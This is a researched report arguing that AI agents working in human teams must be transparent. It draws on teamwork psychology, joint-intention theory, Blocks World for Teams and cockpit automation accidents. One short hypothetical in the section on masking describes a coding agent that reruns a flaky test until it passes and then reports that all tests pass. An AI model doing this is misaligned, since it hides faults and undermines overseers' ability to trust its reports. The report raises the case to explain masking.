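# Why hard-to-follow software agents need to be transparent to the people who work with them

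## The argument: cooperation needs teammates who can be followed

Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, defines human-agent teaming as at least one human and one AI agent collaborating towards a common goal. The agent may be a program that advises a doctor, the flight management system of an airliner or a robot that searches a burning building. The field that studies and designs such teamwork draws on older research into human teams and cockpit automation. Most people in the field agree that humans must be able to follow what the agents are doing, and *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), the National Academies' survey of the state of the art, describes the need for sufficiently transparent AI systems as widely recognised.

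A case from Verhagen's thesis shows where the need comes from. In May 2025, the fire brigade of Limburg-Noord in the Netherlands used its remote-controlled robot at a real fire for the first time. The robot put out flames from outside a large shop and then went in, where hazardous substances made it too dangerous for the crew. Somebody had to steer it, which is hard when visibility is low and adds to the workload of people who are already busy, so the brigade would like a robot that acts more on its own. But a firefighter who no longer chooses where the robot goes needs another way to find out where it is going.

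### The terms

An *agent* is software, with or without a robot body, that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with some independence from its user. Its *autonomy* is how much it decides and does without a person's direction. Engineers often grade autonomy on a scale that goes back to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in the 1970s. The scale runs from a computer that offers no help and leaves every decision to the person, to one that decides everything and ignores the person. Bradshaw, Dignum and colleagues hold that autonomy results from the system, the task and the situation together, so it is not really a property of the system. Even a very simple machine can run by itself if the task is narrow enough. Calling an agent "highly autonomous" is therefore of little use to its teammates unless they also know the task and the situation.

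*Joint activity* is work in which several parties coordinate their actions towards a common result. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) takes the idea from Herbert Clark's work on conversation and sets two conditions for it. The parties must intend to work together, and each one's actions must depend significantly on what the others do. Two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms are not engaged in joint activity, and neither are two researchers who write separate halves of a paper in parallel and then join them.

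That second condition is *interdependence*, meaning the ways in which one party's work needs, or would benefit from, what another party does. Verhagen separates required interdependence, where one party lacks the skill, knowledge or resources to do the job alone, from opportunistic interdependence, where each could manage alone but they do better together. A fallen beam that neither firefighter nor robot can move alone creates the required kind. Telling each other which rooms they have already searched is an example of the opportunistic kind, since they could search without doing so, but less effectively.

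*Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) uses *opacity* to mean team members' inability to stay aware enough of one another's state and actions for the team to work well. The definition comes from their earlier paper, *The fundamental principle of coactive design* (2011). It makes opacity a relation between an agent and a team, so the same agent can be opaque in one team and not in another. Machine-learning researchers instead use the word for inner workings, calling a neural network opaque when nobody can tell how it gets from input to output. In Johnson and colleagues' sense, even a twenty-line program that anyone could read is opaque if its teammate cannot tell where it is or what it is carrying.

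If opacity is defined as too little awareness for the team to do well, then "opacity harms teams" is true by definition, and no experiment could refute it. Experiments can still establish how much awareness a given task requires and which agents leave people with less than that.

*Transparency* is the degree to which teammates can tell what an agent is doing, why, and what it will do next. An *explanation* is a message that gives the reason for an action or decision, and is one of several ways to make an agent transparent. For example, a robot that visibly turns towards the kitchen is easier to follow even if it explains nothing. Verhagen's thesis instead defines transparency as disclosing information and explainability as clarifying it. In one of its examples, a rescue robot discloses its goal of saving all injured children first, then clarifies the goal by linking it to the norm that children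 are the most vulnerable. Under that definition, transparency is a property of the system and does not depend on what the user understands, so a screen of goals that nobody has time to read would still count. It should not count for a team, so this report defines transparency by what teammates can tell.

Transparency and explainable AI also differ in timing. In *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Endsley describes useful transparency as current and prospective, and explainable AI as mainly retrospective, helping people build up a picture of how the system works. Someone about to walk through a door needs to know whether the robot is coming the other way. An explanation of the robot's route choices last week is little help at that moment, though it may help the person anticipate its choices next week.

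### What joint activity requires

Klein and colleagues compared conversation with relay races, driving in traffic and the coaching of school football teams, and drew four requirements from the comparison. They treat one as the foundation, a usually tacit agreement they call the *Basic Compact*. Those who enter into it agree to relax some of their own short-term goals, repair misunderstandings when they notice them, and tell the others before they drop out.

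Their example is a convoy of two cars. Alice knows the way home from a party and Bob does not, so he follows her car. If they have agreed on this directly, Alice drives more slowly than usual, avoids the complicated short cut and does not go off alone without a signal. If Bob has only heard through a go-between that Alice might lead, the same drive can fail. Alice turns down a string of side streets, Bob concludes that she is lost and gives up, and Alice circles back to look for him. Bob interprets the same turns differently in the second case because the agreement behind them is in doubt.

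Cooperation also requires mutual predictability. Each party must be able to predict the others' actions with reasonable accuracy, including how long they will take and how hard they will be, and must be predictable in return. Shared routines help because they make inaction informative. If everyone on a crew knows that whoever sees smoke calls out, silence means that nobody has seen smoke. The crew can't infer this from an agent's silence if they don't know the agent's routines.

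Mutual directability means that each party can change what the others are doing during the work, as conditions and priorities shift. Klein and colleagues regard it as central to a team's resilience. Partners who share a space are not coordinating if the way one does a task has no effect on the other.

The remaining requirement is *common ground*, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share and rely on when they communicate. It lets a relay runner shout "stick" and have a teammate reach back for the baton. Klein and colleagues stress that common ground is a process of checking and repair that never reaches perfection. They illustrate this with an army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large display shared by the whole command post. The brigade commander saw it and still radioed a staff member to point it out, because the commander couldn't tell from the display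 whether the staff member had noticed.

Transparency is a means to the items on the list rather than one of them. Teammates cannot predict an agent they cannot follow, and they can hardly redirect it in time if they do not see it going wrong. The Basic Compact also requires teammates to signal trouble, so an agent that fails silently breaks it.

Researchers disagree about whether software can enter into such a compact. In 2004 Klein and colleagues judged that no automation existing or on the horizon could do so fully, but that agents might eventually take part the way a young child can. The computer scientist William Clancey, whom they cite, would have dropped the word "teamwork" and called agents assistants, because he held that true collaboration takes a partner with projects of its own. Klein and colleagues kept the word because they found it a useful guide for design. The case for transparency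 doesn't depend on who is right, because people need to know certain things about an agent they depend on whether or not it has commitments.

### The argument, step by step

In these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Interdependent work needs coordination, exchange of information and *backup behaviour*, which means noticing that a teammate is overloaded or failing, and helping or taking over.
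2. Each of these needs a model of the teammate: a picture of what it is doing, what it can do and what it will do next.
3. People build such models from what they observe, what others tell them and what they assume.
4. Some agents give people too little on all three counts.
5. Designers must therefore make those agents transparent, to the degree that the interdependence demands.

The first three steps are largely conceptual, though each has an empirical part. Interdependent work needs coordination more or less by definition, because if one party's work depends on another's, somebody has to fit the two together. The need for backup rests more on the observation that partners get tired, overloaded and stuck, and a team with short, easy and reliable tasks might rarely need it. Backup is worth having in a relay race, where the waiting runner watches the incoming one and, if that runner's form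 looks ragged, may start more slowly to take the baton sooner.

How safe step 2 is depends on what "model" means. The step is close to a truism if any basis for expecting one thing rather than another counts as a model. If a model has to be a full picture of the partner's goals, knowledge and limits, which research on shared mental models tries to measure, the step is an empirical claim, and some of Klein and colleagues' own cases count against it. Drivers on a fast road coordinate with strangers by relying on traffic rules, indicators and brake lights. During an operation, the whole surgical team can know the next move with hardly a word once a certain piece of anatomy is exposed. Here convention, or the visible state of the work, replaces much of the knowledge of the partner that people would otherwise need. A person may therefore need only a quite limited model of a partner, and how limited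 will vary with the task.

Step 3 classifies the sources as assumption, observation and communication, and it is hard to think of a fourth. How well each works when the teammate is a machine is an empirical question. Assumption seems to work badly. Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, point out that knowing a teammate is human already tells you a lot about them, such as their memory capacity and working speed, while agents differ far more from one another. Klein and colleagues add that people often read a colleague by asking what they themselves would be thinking in that position, which does not usually work with agents. If both are right, people have to learn about agents through observation and communication what they could assume about a human teammate.

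Step 4 is an empirical claim about some agents, not all. The clearest case in Klein and colleagues' chapter comes from a simulator study by Nadine Sarter and David Woods. A pilot programs the flight automation for a landing, with altitude limits at points along the way. Air traffic control then changes the runway, and the pilot enters the new one. The software accepts the change and deletes the altitude limits, although they still apply. No message reports the deletion, and the only sign of it is that two indications disappear from the display. The deletion is even easier to miss because pilots assume the software will keep the limits in place, as a human colleague would. Of 18 experienced pilots, 4 never noticed or understood what had happened, and 12 of the other 14 could not recover before the aircraft broke the limits. The study covers one system in one simulator, so it shows that such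 agents exist but not how common they are.

The fifth step is a recommendation, and it does not follow from the other four. A designer who accepts those four could instead reduce the interdependence, by giving the agent a separate piece of work, or reduce the agent's autonomy. Klein and colleagues describe a third option, policies, which are rules enforced from outside the agent's own code that limit what it may do. A policy makes an agent more predictable without showing anybody more of what it is doing. Step 5 therefore needs two unstated premises, that people take in what the agent shows them and act better for it, and that transparency has fewer drawbacks than the alternatives. Neither is obvious, and most of the argument's empirical risk lies in them. Signals take time to send and attention to read, and Klein and colleagues warn against partners that send a flood of low-level messages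 as well as those that work in silence.

The last clause of step 5, about degree, makes the conclusion weaker but much more plausible. Verhagen starts from the idea that an agent's autonomy and its interdependence with people together determine what those people need to know about it. An agent that works alone on a separate job may need to tell its colleagues little more than whether it has finished or failed, but an agent that shares their rooms, tools and deadlines needs to tell them much more.

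### The rules of Blocks World for Teams

Much of this is easier to see in a game. *Joint Activity Testbed* (Johnson, Jonker and colleagues, 2009) introduced Blocks World for Teams, which Johnson and colleagues also used in their 2012 experiment on autonomy. It adapts Blocks World, a classic AI planning problem in which a single player stacks blocks that lie in full view on a table. The team version hides the blocks and has two or more players, who may be people, software agents or both.

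The map has nine rooms, a hall and a drop zone. The rooms contain randomly coloured blocks, and the team must deliver blocks to the drop zone in a given order of colours, as fast as possible. Players cannot see each other, and they see only the blocks in the room they are in. According to Harbers and colleagues, a player carries one block at a time. Any block dropped in the hall disappears from the game, as does a block of the wrong colour dropped in the drop zone. Only one player at a time can be in a room or in the drop zone, and anyone else who tries to enter gets a red bar, which shows that it is occupied. All players see the same status bar, which shows the colours the team has to deliver, and they can message each other in a chat window.

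The hiding is deliberate. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues explain in *RT4T* that people coordinate a good deal by watching each other, and that these cues are hard for an experimenter to detect and measure. Without them, the players have to coordinate through messages, which the software can restrict and record. Experimenters can also change how much the players see, and raise or lower their interdependence by making the order of colours more or less complex.

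A single player could fetch every block alone, so the interdependence is mostly opportunistic. But two players who do not coordinate will search the same room twice, or arrive at the drop zone with two red blocks when the team needs one. The three sources in step 3 are all present here. A player can observe a partner only through the status bar and the red bar. The partner may also send messages saying where it is, what it has found and which colour it plans to fetch next. The player has to assume the rest. Even messages can mislead. Harbers and colleagues mention a player who announces the delivery of an orange block and then does not deliver it, and a yellow block that is no longer in the room when a teammate gets there.

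## How teammates use their models of one another

Suppose two people, Anna and Joost, play Blocks World for Teams and have to deliver a red, a blue, a yellow and a green block, in that order. According to steps 1 and 2 of the argument, each needs a model of the other to coordinate, exchange information and provide backup. Coordination requires a much smaller model than backup does.

### What two players need to know

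To coordinate, teammates first have to avoid duplicating work. Two players who each visit four of the nine rooms at random will see about 6.2 different rooms between them on average, compared with eight if they divide the rooms up first. Once they start to deliver, timing matters too. When Joost is carrying a blue block, he has to know whether the red one has been delivered, because a blue block that he drops too early disappears from the game. The status bar shows him that, but not that Anna has picked up a blue block as well. If he knows which colour she is going for, he can fetch a different one; otherwise, one of them makes the trip for nothing.

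A simple agreement can replace most of this knowledge. If Anna takes red and yellow and Joost takes blue and green, each only has to trust the other to stick to the agreement, and both can use the status bar for timing. Traffic rules similarly let drivers who have never met coordinate with each other.

Information exchange is harder to settle in advance. Anna goes into a room for a yellow block and finds a blue one next to it. Whether she should tell Joost depends on what he is looking for and what he has already seen. If he has seven rooms left to search and only one of them contains a blue block, he will visit four on average to find it, so her message saves him about three visits. If he is already carrying a blue block, reading the message only wastes a moment of his time. If Anna doesn't know how far he has got, she can keep quiet and risk leaving him with a long search, or she can report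 every block in every room and leave him to find the useful line in the chat.

In *Multi-Agent Systems*, a review of computer agents that work in groups with people, Gal and Grosz (2022) count unneeded alerts and requests for irrelevant information as burdens on the people who receive them. They describe an algorithm by Ofra Amir and colleagues that picks out the information most relevant to each team member. In a laboratory study, people who received information selected this way got more done and felt less burdened than people using standard interfaces.

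Backing up a teammate requires the most knowledge. Joost announces that he has a blue block and is on his way. The trip should take half a minute, but after a full minute the status bar still shows blue as the next colour. Anna can notice the problem only because she knows roughly how long the trip takes, and she then has to guess the cause. Joost may have dropped the block in the hall, where it is lost, so nobody can deliver yellow until somebody finds another blue one. Or he may have stopped to look into a room, and a second blue block from Anna would be wasted effort. To decide whether to help, she needs to know what he is doing, whether she could do it sooner herself, and how much helping would set back her own work.

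No way of dividing the colours settles that for her. An agreement can at most require a player who loses a block to report it, and a player who hasn't noticed the loss can't. Step 2 is therefore weakest for coordination, where a convention is often enough, and strongest for backup, which people need mainly when the conventions have stopped working.

### Watching, helping and talking

In *Is There a "Big Five" in Teamwork?*, Salas, Sims and Burke (2005) call this kind of watching mutual performance monitoring and make it one of five components of teamwork. The others are team leadership, backup behaviour, adaptability and team orientation, which is roughly a preference for working with others and taking their input seriously. Monitoring means keeping track of teammates' work while doing your own, to catch slips and overload early. Because Salas and colleagues count noticing a problem as monitoring,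 backup behaviour is only the response, which can also be advice.

Monitoring alone would not have helped Anna, because a status bar that has not moved for a minute is informative only to someone who knows how long a delivery takes. Salas and colleagues therefore hold that the five components need supporting mechanisms, including shared mental models and closed-loop communication, in which the receiver confirms a message and the sender checks that it was received as intended. Medical researchers also infer shared mental models from how a team behaves. *High-performing trauma teams*, a study of emergency care, treats it as a sign of a shared mental model when a team leader gives information or help before anybody asks.

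Players of Blocks World have to monitor one another by talking. Johnson and colleagues had twelve people play in teams of two, three, four, five, six and eight, and let them talk freely. Typically, about 60% of what they said were updates on progress ("I've got the red one") and on the state of the world ("there's a blue one in here"), though the teams could have finished the task without these updates.

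As the order of colours became more complex, the players depended more on one another and tried to coordinate more often. On the easier tasks they mostly told each other where the blocks were and who should do what. On the harder ones those messages became less important and progress updates dominated. This makes sense because, in a strict order, what a player can usefully do next depends on how far the others have got.

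The study is small, and Johnson and colleagues report no statistical test of the pattern. The six team sizes add up to 28 places, so many of the twelve people must have played in more than one team. The study shows what people chose to say, but not whether their updates made the teams faster.

### Shared knowledge and divided knowledge

Research on human teams has two main concepts for what Anna and Joost know. One is *shared mental models*, the compatible pictures that different members have of the task and of one another. The task part includes the order of the colours, the rule that dropped blocks disappear and how long a delivery takes. The team part covers who is after which block, who is good at what and who tends to forget things. The idea became popular around 1990, when Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas noticed that expert teams could often coordinate without talking. *The cognitive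 underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) gives the everyday example of a sales team whose members all have the same minimum figure in mind when they speak of success.

*Transactive memory*, a concept from the psychologist Daniel Wegner, is about knowing who knows what. Each member remembers their own part and whom to ask about the rest. In a design team, one person may be the expert on user interfaces and another on hardware, and the team benefits if everybody knows this. Anna doesn't have to remember what is in the rooms Joost has searched, as long as she remembers that he searched them and can ask him.

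Teammates would lose this advantage if their knowledge overlapped completely. If Anna and Joost each knew everything the other knew, both would have had to read and remember a report on every room, and together they would remember no more than either did alone. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a scientific team in which one researcher chooses the hypothesis, another oversees the data, an agent writes the analysis code and a statistician reviews the result. The members may know different things and even disagree, as long as they understand their differences well enough to coordinate.

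Teammates' knowledge can also overlap too much. Harbers and colleagues warn that complete overlap leads to groupthink, where nobody questions the team's single view of the task. In the scientific team, a statistician who had absorbed all the assumptions behind the code would be a poor reviewer of it. But teammates with no shared knowledge could not coordinate, because they would not even know whom to ask.

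How much team members' mental models need to overlap probably depends on how far members can rely on one another's expertise. Harbers and colleagues cite a comparison by Nandkeolyar in which shared mental models and transactive memory both predicted good performance in most cases. The exceptions were mainly teams of highly specialised members who trusted one another's knowledge, where a high level of shared models did not always go with high performance. Similarly, someone working with an agent would need to know what the agent is good for and how its current activity affects their own, but would not need to see most of what it has stored.

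### How strongly this knowledge goes with performance

Psychologists use *team cognition* as the umbrella term for both concepts. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 65 studies of it in a meta-analysis. Team cognition had a correlation of .38 with team performance and .43 with team process, which covers activities such as planning, coordination and backup. On this scale, 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Both figures are corrected for measurement error.

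Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues repeated the analysis seven years later with nearly twice as many studies and found correlations of .35 with performance and .38 with process. They estimate that the true correlation with performance lies between .16 and .55 in most kinds of team. In *Conditioning team cognition*, Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021) again found a correlation of .35 with performance, but this is hardly independent confirmation, because the two papers share several authors and each pools 107 results on performance.

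A correlation of .35 means that team cognition accounts for about 12% of the variance in performance. If both are normally distributed, about 61% of teams with above-average cognition also perform above average, compared with 50% if there were no link. That is a respectable result for research on teams, but it falls far short of showing that cooperation is impossible without a good model of your partner.

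Grote and Kozlowski (2023), in *Teamwork doesn't just happen*, report a meta-analytic correlation of .42 between information sharing and performance. Cognition also seems to contribute to performance beyond the effects of team process and cohesion. In DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus's data, process and cohesion together explained 11.6% of the variance in performance, and adding cognition raised this to 18.4%.

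It is less clear which form of knowledge matters more. In the 2010 analysis, transactive memory was more closely linked to performance than shared models were (.44 against .32). In the larger 2017 database the order is reversed (.29 against .39), so neither ranking is a strong basis for conclusions. Transactive memory is more closely linked to process in both analyses, but many of the studies measure it with a questionnaire by Kyle Lewis that asks members, among other things, how well they coordinate, so part of that link comes from how transactive memory is measured.

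The direction of causation is a bigger problem for step 2. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus expect influence both ways, because people who work together well also get to know one another better. In their data, the correlation between transactive memory and team process was .78 in non-experimental studies and .49 in experiments. The lower figure is still large, but the difference is a reason to be cautious about the non-experimental results. Ratings may also inflate the results. The correlation with performance was .44 when someone judged the team's work and .31 when it was measured objectively, possibly because judges give credit to teams that look well coordinated.

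If the argument is right, models of teammates should also matter more when the work is more interdependent. The evidence for this is mixed. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that shared mental models were more strongly linked with process in highly interdependent teams than in moderately interdependent ones (.34 against .21), but less strongly linked with performance (.28 against .38). The link between transactive memory and performance was .44 in both kinds of team. These results give the prediction little support, but they don't refute it, because the comparisons are between different sets of studies that also differ in other ways.

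Niler and colleagues offer a different account, in which team cognition matters most when little else supports the team. The link was strongest in teams whose members differed in characteristics such as gender or culture (.42) and in teams that depended heavily on outsiders (.41). On this view, a common background or a clear line of authority can partly substitute for knowledge of one another. Time spent together as a team was also expected to be a substitute, but it made no meaningful difference. If the account extends to agents, knowledge of one another would matter more because a person and an agent have no common background, but it would matter less when it is clear who is in charge, as it very often is.

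### Joint intentions and SharedPlans

Researchers in multi-agent systems, the branch of AI that studies groups of agents, arrived at some of the same requirements because getting programs to work together meant defining exactly what working together consists of. Gal and Grosz explain that the resulting models define collaboration by an overarching goal that all members share. A self-driving car and a pedestrian have to coordinate, but they are not a team because they have no such goal.

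A shared goal isn't enough, as Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque showed in *Teamwork* (1991), the source of Klein and colleagues' two-car convoy story. Suppose Anna and Joost each want a blue block in the drop zone, and each will drop that goal once they believe it has been achieved, is impossible, or no longer has a purpose. Joost then loses the last blue block in the game. He concludes that the goal is impossible and moves on to something else without telling Anna, who keeps searching. They have failed as a team even though each behaved sensibly as an individual.

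Cohen and Levesque's remedy is the *joint persistent goal*. A team's members have such a goal to achieve *p*, for a reason *q*, when three conditions hold.

1. They mutually believe that *p* is not yet true.
2. They mutually know that they all want *p* to become true.
3. Until they mutually believe that *p* is true, that *p* can never be true, or that *q* no longer holds, they mutually believe that each of them has *p* as a *weak achievement goal*.

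Teammates mutually believe something when each of them believes it, believes that the others believe it, believes that the others believe that they do, and so on. A member has a weak achievement goal if they are still trying to bring *p* about, or if they have privately concluded that *p* is achieved, impossible or irrelevant and now have the goal of making this mutually believed. When Joost discovers that there are no blue blocks left, he may stop looking for one, but he now has the goal of letting Anna know. A *joint intention* is the members' commitment of this kind to carry out an action together, while mutually believing that they are doing so.

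Because of this duty, Anna can take Joost's silence to mean that he is still trying. Strictly, mutual belief requires an endless series of beliefs about each other's beliefs, so in practice teammates settle for a message and a confirmation. The duty also covers much less than people actually say. It requires Joost to report that the blue block is in, or lost, but not Anna to mention a block she happens to have seen. Johnson and colleagues' players often made such remarks when they could talk freely.

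Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus cover more of this in their theory of *SharedPlans* (1996). Roughly, a group has a SharedPlan for an action if its members agree on a way of doing it, if each part has a member or subgroup that intends to do it and can, and if all members intend that the others succeed in their parts. The plan may be incomplete when they start. Members must believe that a partner can do their part but need not know how, which is close to a formal version of transactive memory. The intention that others succeed gives members a reason to help, to keep out of one another's way and to pass on useful information, so backup follows from the plan itself.

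These theories show that a commitment to work together, when spelled out, includes beliefs about the partner. Because they are definitions, they aren't evidence about how people behave. Lindley and colleagues point out that such formal models often come from controlled settings with specific tasks, known teams and members all active at the same time. Gal and Grosz describe a later extension of SharedPlans that removes one such simplification by allowing for an agent that does not know which of several plans a person is following.

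### Does the reasoning carry over to machines?

Almost all the evidence so far concerns people working with people, and some researchers doubt that much of it applies to machines. In 2007, Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass compared robots with what human teams require of a good teammate. They argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, that they may therefore prove untrustworthy, and that human teams will not accept them. They wanted designers to consider other ways of organizing groups of people and robots. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman also objects to the metaphor of machines as teammates. He thinks it tempts designers to imitate people instead of building powerful tools under human control, and that it blurs the responsibility of those who build and use the machine.

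A newer complaint is that the word "team" no longer distinguishes anything. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) sorts 54 experiments from 53 papers using categories from the psychology of human teams. In the largest group, of 18 studies, a program recommends and one person decides. The person could do the whole task alone, and Hughes and Habli find it hard to explain how the program is more than a tool. In other studies, people and programs play a football-like video game side by side, or two people and an AI navigator fly a photographic mission.

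Requiring a team to include an AI that has unique capabilities and that people see as a teammate excludes 25 of the 54 studies (46%). Hughes and Habli add that even a calculator could, with some generosity, be described in terms of interdependence, and they ask whether a framework built for human teams is too restrictive. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), an audit of the same field, also warns reviewers not to pool results about one person taking advice with results from a classroom or a clinic. *The big five model of teamwork and human autonomy teams* (2026) notes a debate over whether Salas and colleagues' model is still relevant now that machines are joining teams.

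Teammates need models of one another because they are interdependent, not because they resemble people. Johnson and colleagues consider interdependence among participants critical to the design of human-agent systems. The National Academies accept an AI system as a team member if it takes on roles and responsibilities and can function interdependently, which requires no sense of self. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) also uses the word "teammate" while explicitly excluding personhood from its meaning.

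The game supports the reply. If a program replaces Joost, a blue block still disappears when it arrives too early, and Anna still needs to know which colour her partner has gone for. She needs to know this just as much if she calls the program a tool, as Shneiderman does. The critics may well be right about the word and how it influences designers, but that would not affect step 2.

But this reply holds only to the extent that the teammates depend on each other. In the assistant studies, the program advises, the person decides, and the interaction usually ends there. Coordination consists of a single handover, and backup consists of checking the recommendation. The first two steps therefore apply only weakly, and results from such experiments are a poor guide to a robot that shares a building with a fire crew. It is hard to say how common such studies are in the wider field, because Hughes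 and Habli searched only for papers up to April 2025 that use the phrase "human-AI team". Their search leaves out much work on robots and on human-agent teams under other names.

The reply also doesn't show that machines will do what human partners do unprompted. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that shared norms and accountability constrain human teammates but do not constrain AI agents in the same way. A colleague who loses the blue block will usually admit it without any formal theory of joint intentions, but a program will report the loss only if someone has built or trained it to. Qadri and colleagues found a related problem when a large technology company placed an agent in the chats and documents of more than 20 of its teams. They interviewed 17 people from 11 of those teams and concluded that the agent was technically capable but struggled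 with the unwritten practices that teamwork relies on.

The correlations from human teams do not transfer either. The .35 figure comes from groups in which everybody could start with a fair idea of what a person is like. Results may be quite different without that starting point, and the early evidence is not encouraging. *AI-teaming* (Schmutz, Outland and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on mixed teams, reports that adding an AI teammate often reduces coordination, communication and trust. Step 2 would predict this if people lack a usable model of the new teammate, and the review attributes some of the loss of trust over time to people who overestimated the AI's capabilities at the start. The drop in communication could have other causes, such as people having less to say to a machine.

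## Why an agent's behaviour can be hard to follow

People who work with an agent may lack a usable model of it for different reasons. Sometimes the agent did something nobody could have seen, and sometimes people watched it closely and still drew the wrong conclusion. A rough way to tell these cases apart is to imagine showing the confused person a complete recording of what the agent did. If the recording would clear up the confusion, the behaviour was out of sight, and a better display might have helped. If the person would still be confused after watching all of it, they need to learn something about the agent, such as what it is good at or which rules it follows.

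In many real cases, an agent's behaviour is hard to follow for more than one reason. In Sarter and Woods's simulator study, a recording would have shown the pilots when the software deleted their altitude limits. But they assumed the limits were still in place, so they had no reason to look.

### Silence

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, blamed accidents in high-risk industries on missing feedback rather than on too much automation, a common explanation in the 1980s. Automatic equipment flew airliners well under normal conditions but gave the crew little or no indication of what it was doing. Norman compared this with Shoshana Zuboff's description of a modern paper mill, where operators who had once walked the floor and could smell, hear and feel the process now sat above it in a soundproof glass control room. The meters there did not give them the same information.

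After people give a machine a command, only feedback can update their understanding of what it is doing. A pilot who gets no new feedback is left with an understanding of the aircraft that dates from the last report.

Sarter and Woods studied *automation surprises*, the moments when a crew discovers that the automation has been doing something they did not expect. Pilots in highly automated cockpits have often wondered what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next.

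People can be silent too. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod. The captain died and seven other people were badly hurt, including the first officer. The first officer had remarked that the approach was too low, but the captain did not reply. He was incapacitated and may already have been dead from a heart attack. In a passage that Norman quotes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates such accidents in the United States, observes that this captain rarely acknowledged calls, so the lack of a reply probably would not have alerted the first officer, but the steep descent and high speed should have.

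The board also cited a simulator study at United Airlines, in which captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. The other crew member took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem.

People can learn something from an agent's silence only if it normally replies. The simplest remedy is therefore a regular sign of activity, because people can notice when it stops. But this shows only that the agent is running. Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argue in *How to make automated systems team players* that users should also be able to see what an agent is doing and what it will do next, relative to the state of the process. The state matters because a descent of 1,500 feet per minute is fine at cruising height but alarming just above the ground.

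Norman acknowledges that accident rates fell as automation spread, and that people usually give automation the credit. The automation's silence is dangerous mainly in the rare cases where the equipment meets something it can't handle and a crew with an outdated understanding of the situation has to take over.

### Masking

An agent can also keep people from noticing a problem by compensating for it. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in its outer right engine. The autopilot kept the aircraft from turning to the right until it reached its limit. The aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew regained control, and it was badly damaged.

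The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and failure to monitor the flight instruments properly, and it listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The crew knew they had an engine problem but missed its effect on the aircraft because the autopilot was compensating for it. Norman uses the accident as evidence of bad design. That is compatible with the NTSB's finding, because the captain could have seen the effect on the instruments, but the autopilot did nothing to make the captain look.

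An autopilot can mask a problem until little time is left to respond. Suppose a fuel leak slowly unbalances an aircraft, so that the autopilot needs another 1% of its available correction every minute. The aircraft flies straight for 100 minutes, so a pilot who watches only the heading sees nothing wrong until the correction runs out. A pilot who watches how much correction the autopilot is using could become suspicious at 20%, with 80 minutes left to find the leak. Ice that builds up on one wing can have the same effect.

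A crew member's report to NASA's voluntary reporting system describes a real leak of this kind at 35,000 feet. The autopilot kept the aircraft level by slowly turning the control wheel in view of three people, and none of them noticed. They found the leak because the second officer saw the fuel level falling in a tank that was not supposed to be feeding the engines, and mentioned it. The captain sent the second officer to the cabin to look at the wing, and only then saw that the wheel was turned to the right. By that time the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

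The wheel's position was visible, but the pilots did not notice it early enough for it to help. Behaviour that is neither hidden nor misunderstood can therefore still be hard to follow, because people can miss a cue that is in front of them. The pilots would probably have understood the wheel's position if they had noticed it earlier, since the captain told the first officer to switch off the autopilot and check after seeing it. Adding another small cue to the cockpit would have been a poor remedy.

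Norman asks what would have happened if the first officer had been flying by hand. The first officer would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". This is a thought experiment, and the case of the Cape Cod captain shows that people don't always speak up. But the imagined remark contains the right information. To see through masking, teammates need to know the result, how much effort the agent is making, and how much more it can make.

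A single alarm threshold is a poor way to warn people. In the invented example, an alarm at 10% would go off in many harmless situations, and an alarm at 95% would leave five minutes to respond. Norman says cockpits already had so many unreliable alarms of this type that the alarms themselves caused difficulty. Norman wanted continual feedback in a natural form, but admitted that nobody yet knew how to provide it. The alternative was to make the automation less capable, so that people would keep doing more of the work themselves.

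Software that controls nothing physical can mask problems as well. Suppose a coding agent reruns an unreliable test until it happens to pass and then reports that all tests pass. The report is true, but the person who receives it needs to know about the reruns, because they are a sign of a fault in the program or the test.

### Unfamiliar strengths and weaknesses

A complete recording would have revealed the fuel leak and the reruns, but it helps much less when people misjudge what an agent can do. People tend to judge a colleague's abilities by comparison with their own, which works fairly well because human abilities usually occur in familiar combinations. Someone who can repair a complicated database in two hours can almost certainly follow a simple instruction about where to save the result.

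METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows how unreliable such inferences are with software. METR, which tests AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled human. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. For an agent running on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, this was about two hours and 17 minutes.

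Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, rather than having a roughly even chance on each task. A person who has seen it complete one two-hour task therefore knows little about how it will do on a different one. Asking it to retry a task it always fails wastes time.

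Newer models can do much longer tasks, but METR still describes AI abilities as "jagged" compared with those of humans. It expects time horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Human specialists are uneven too, but their colleagues mostly know where their weaknesses are.

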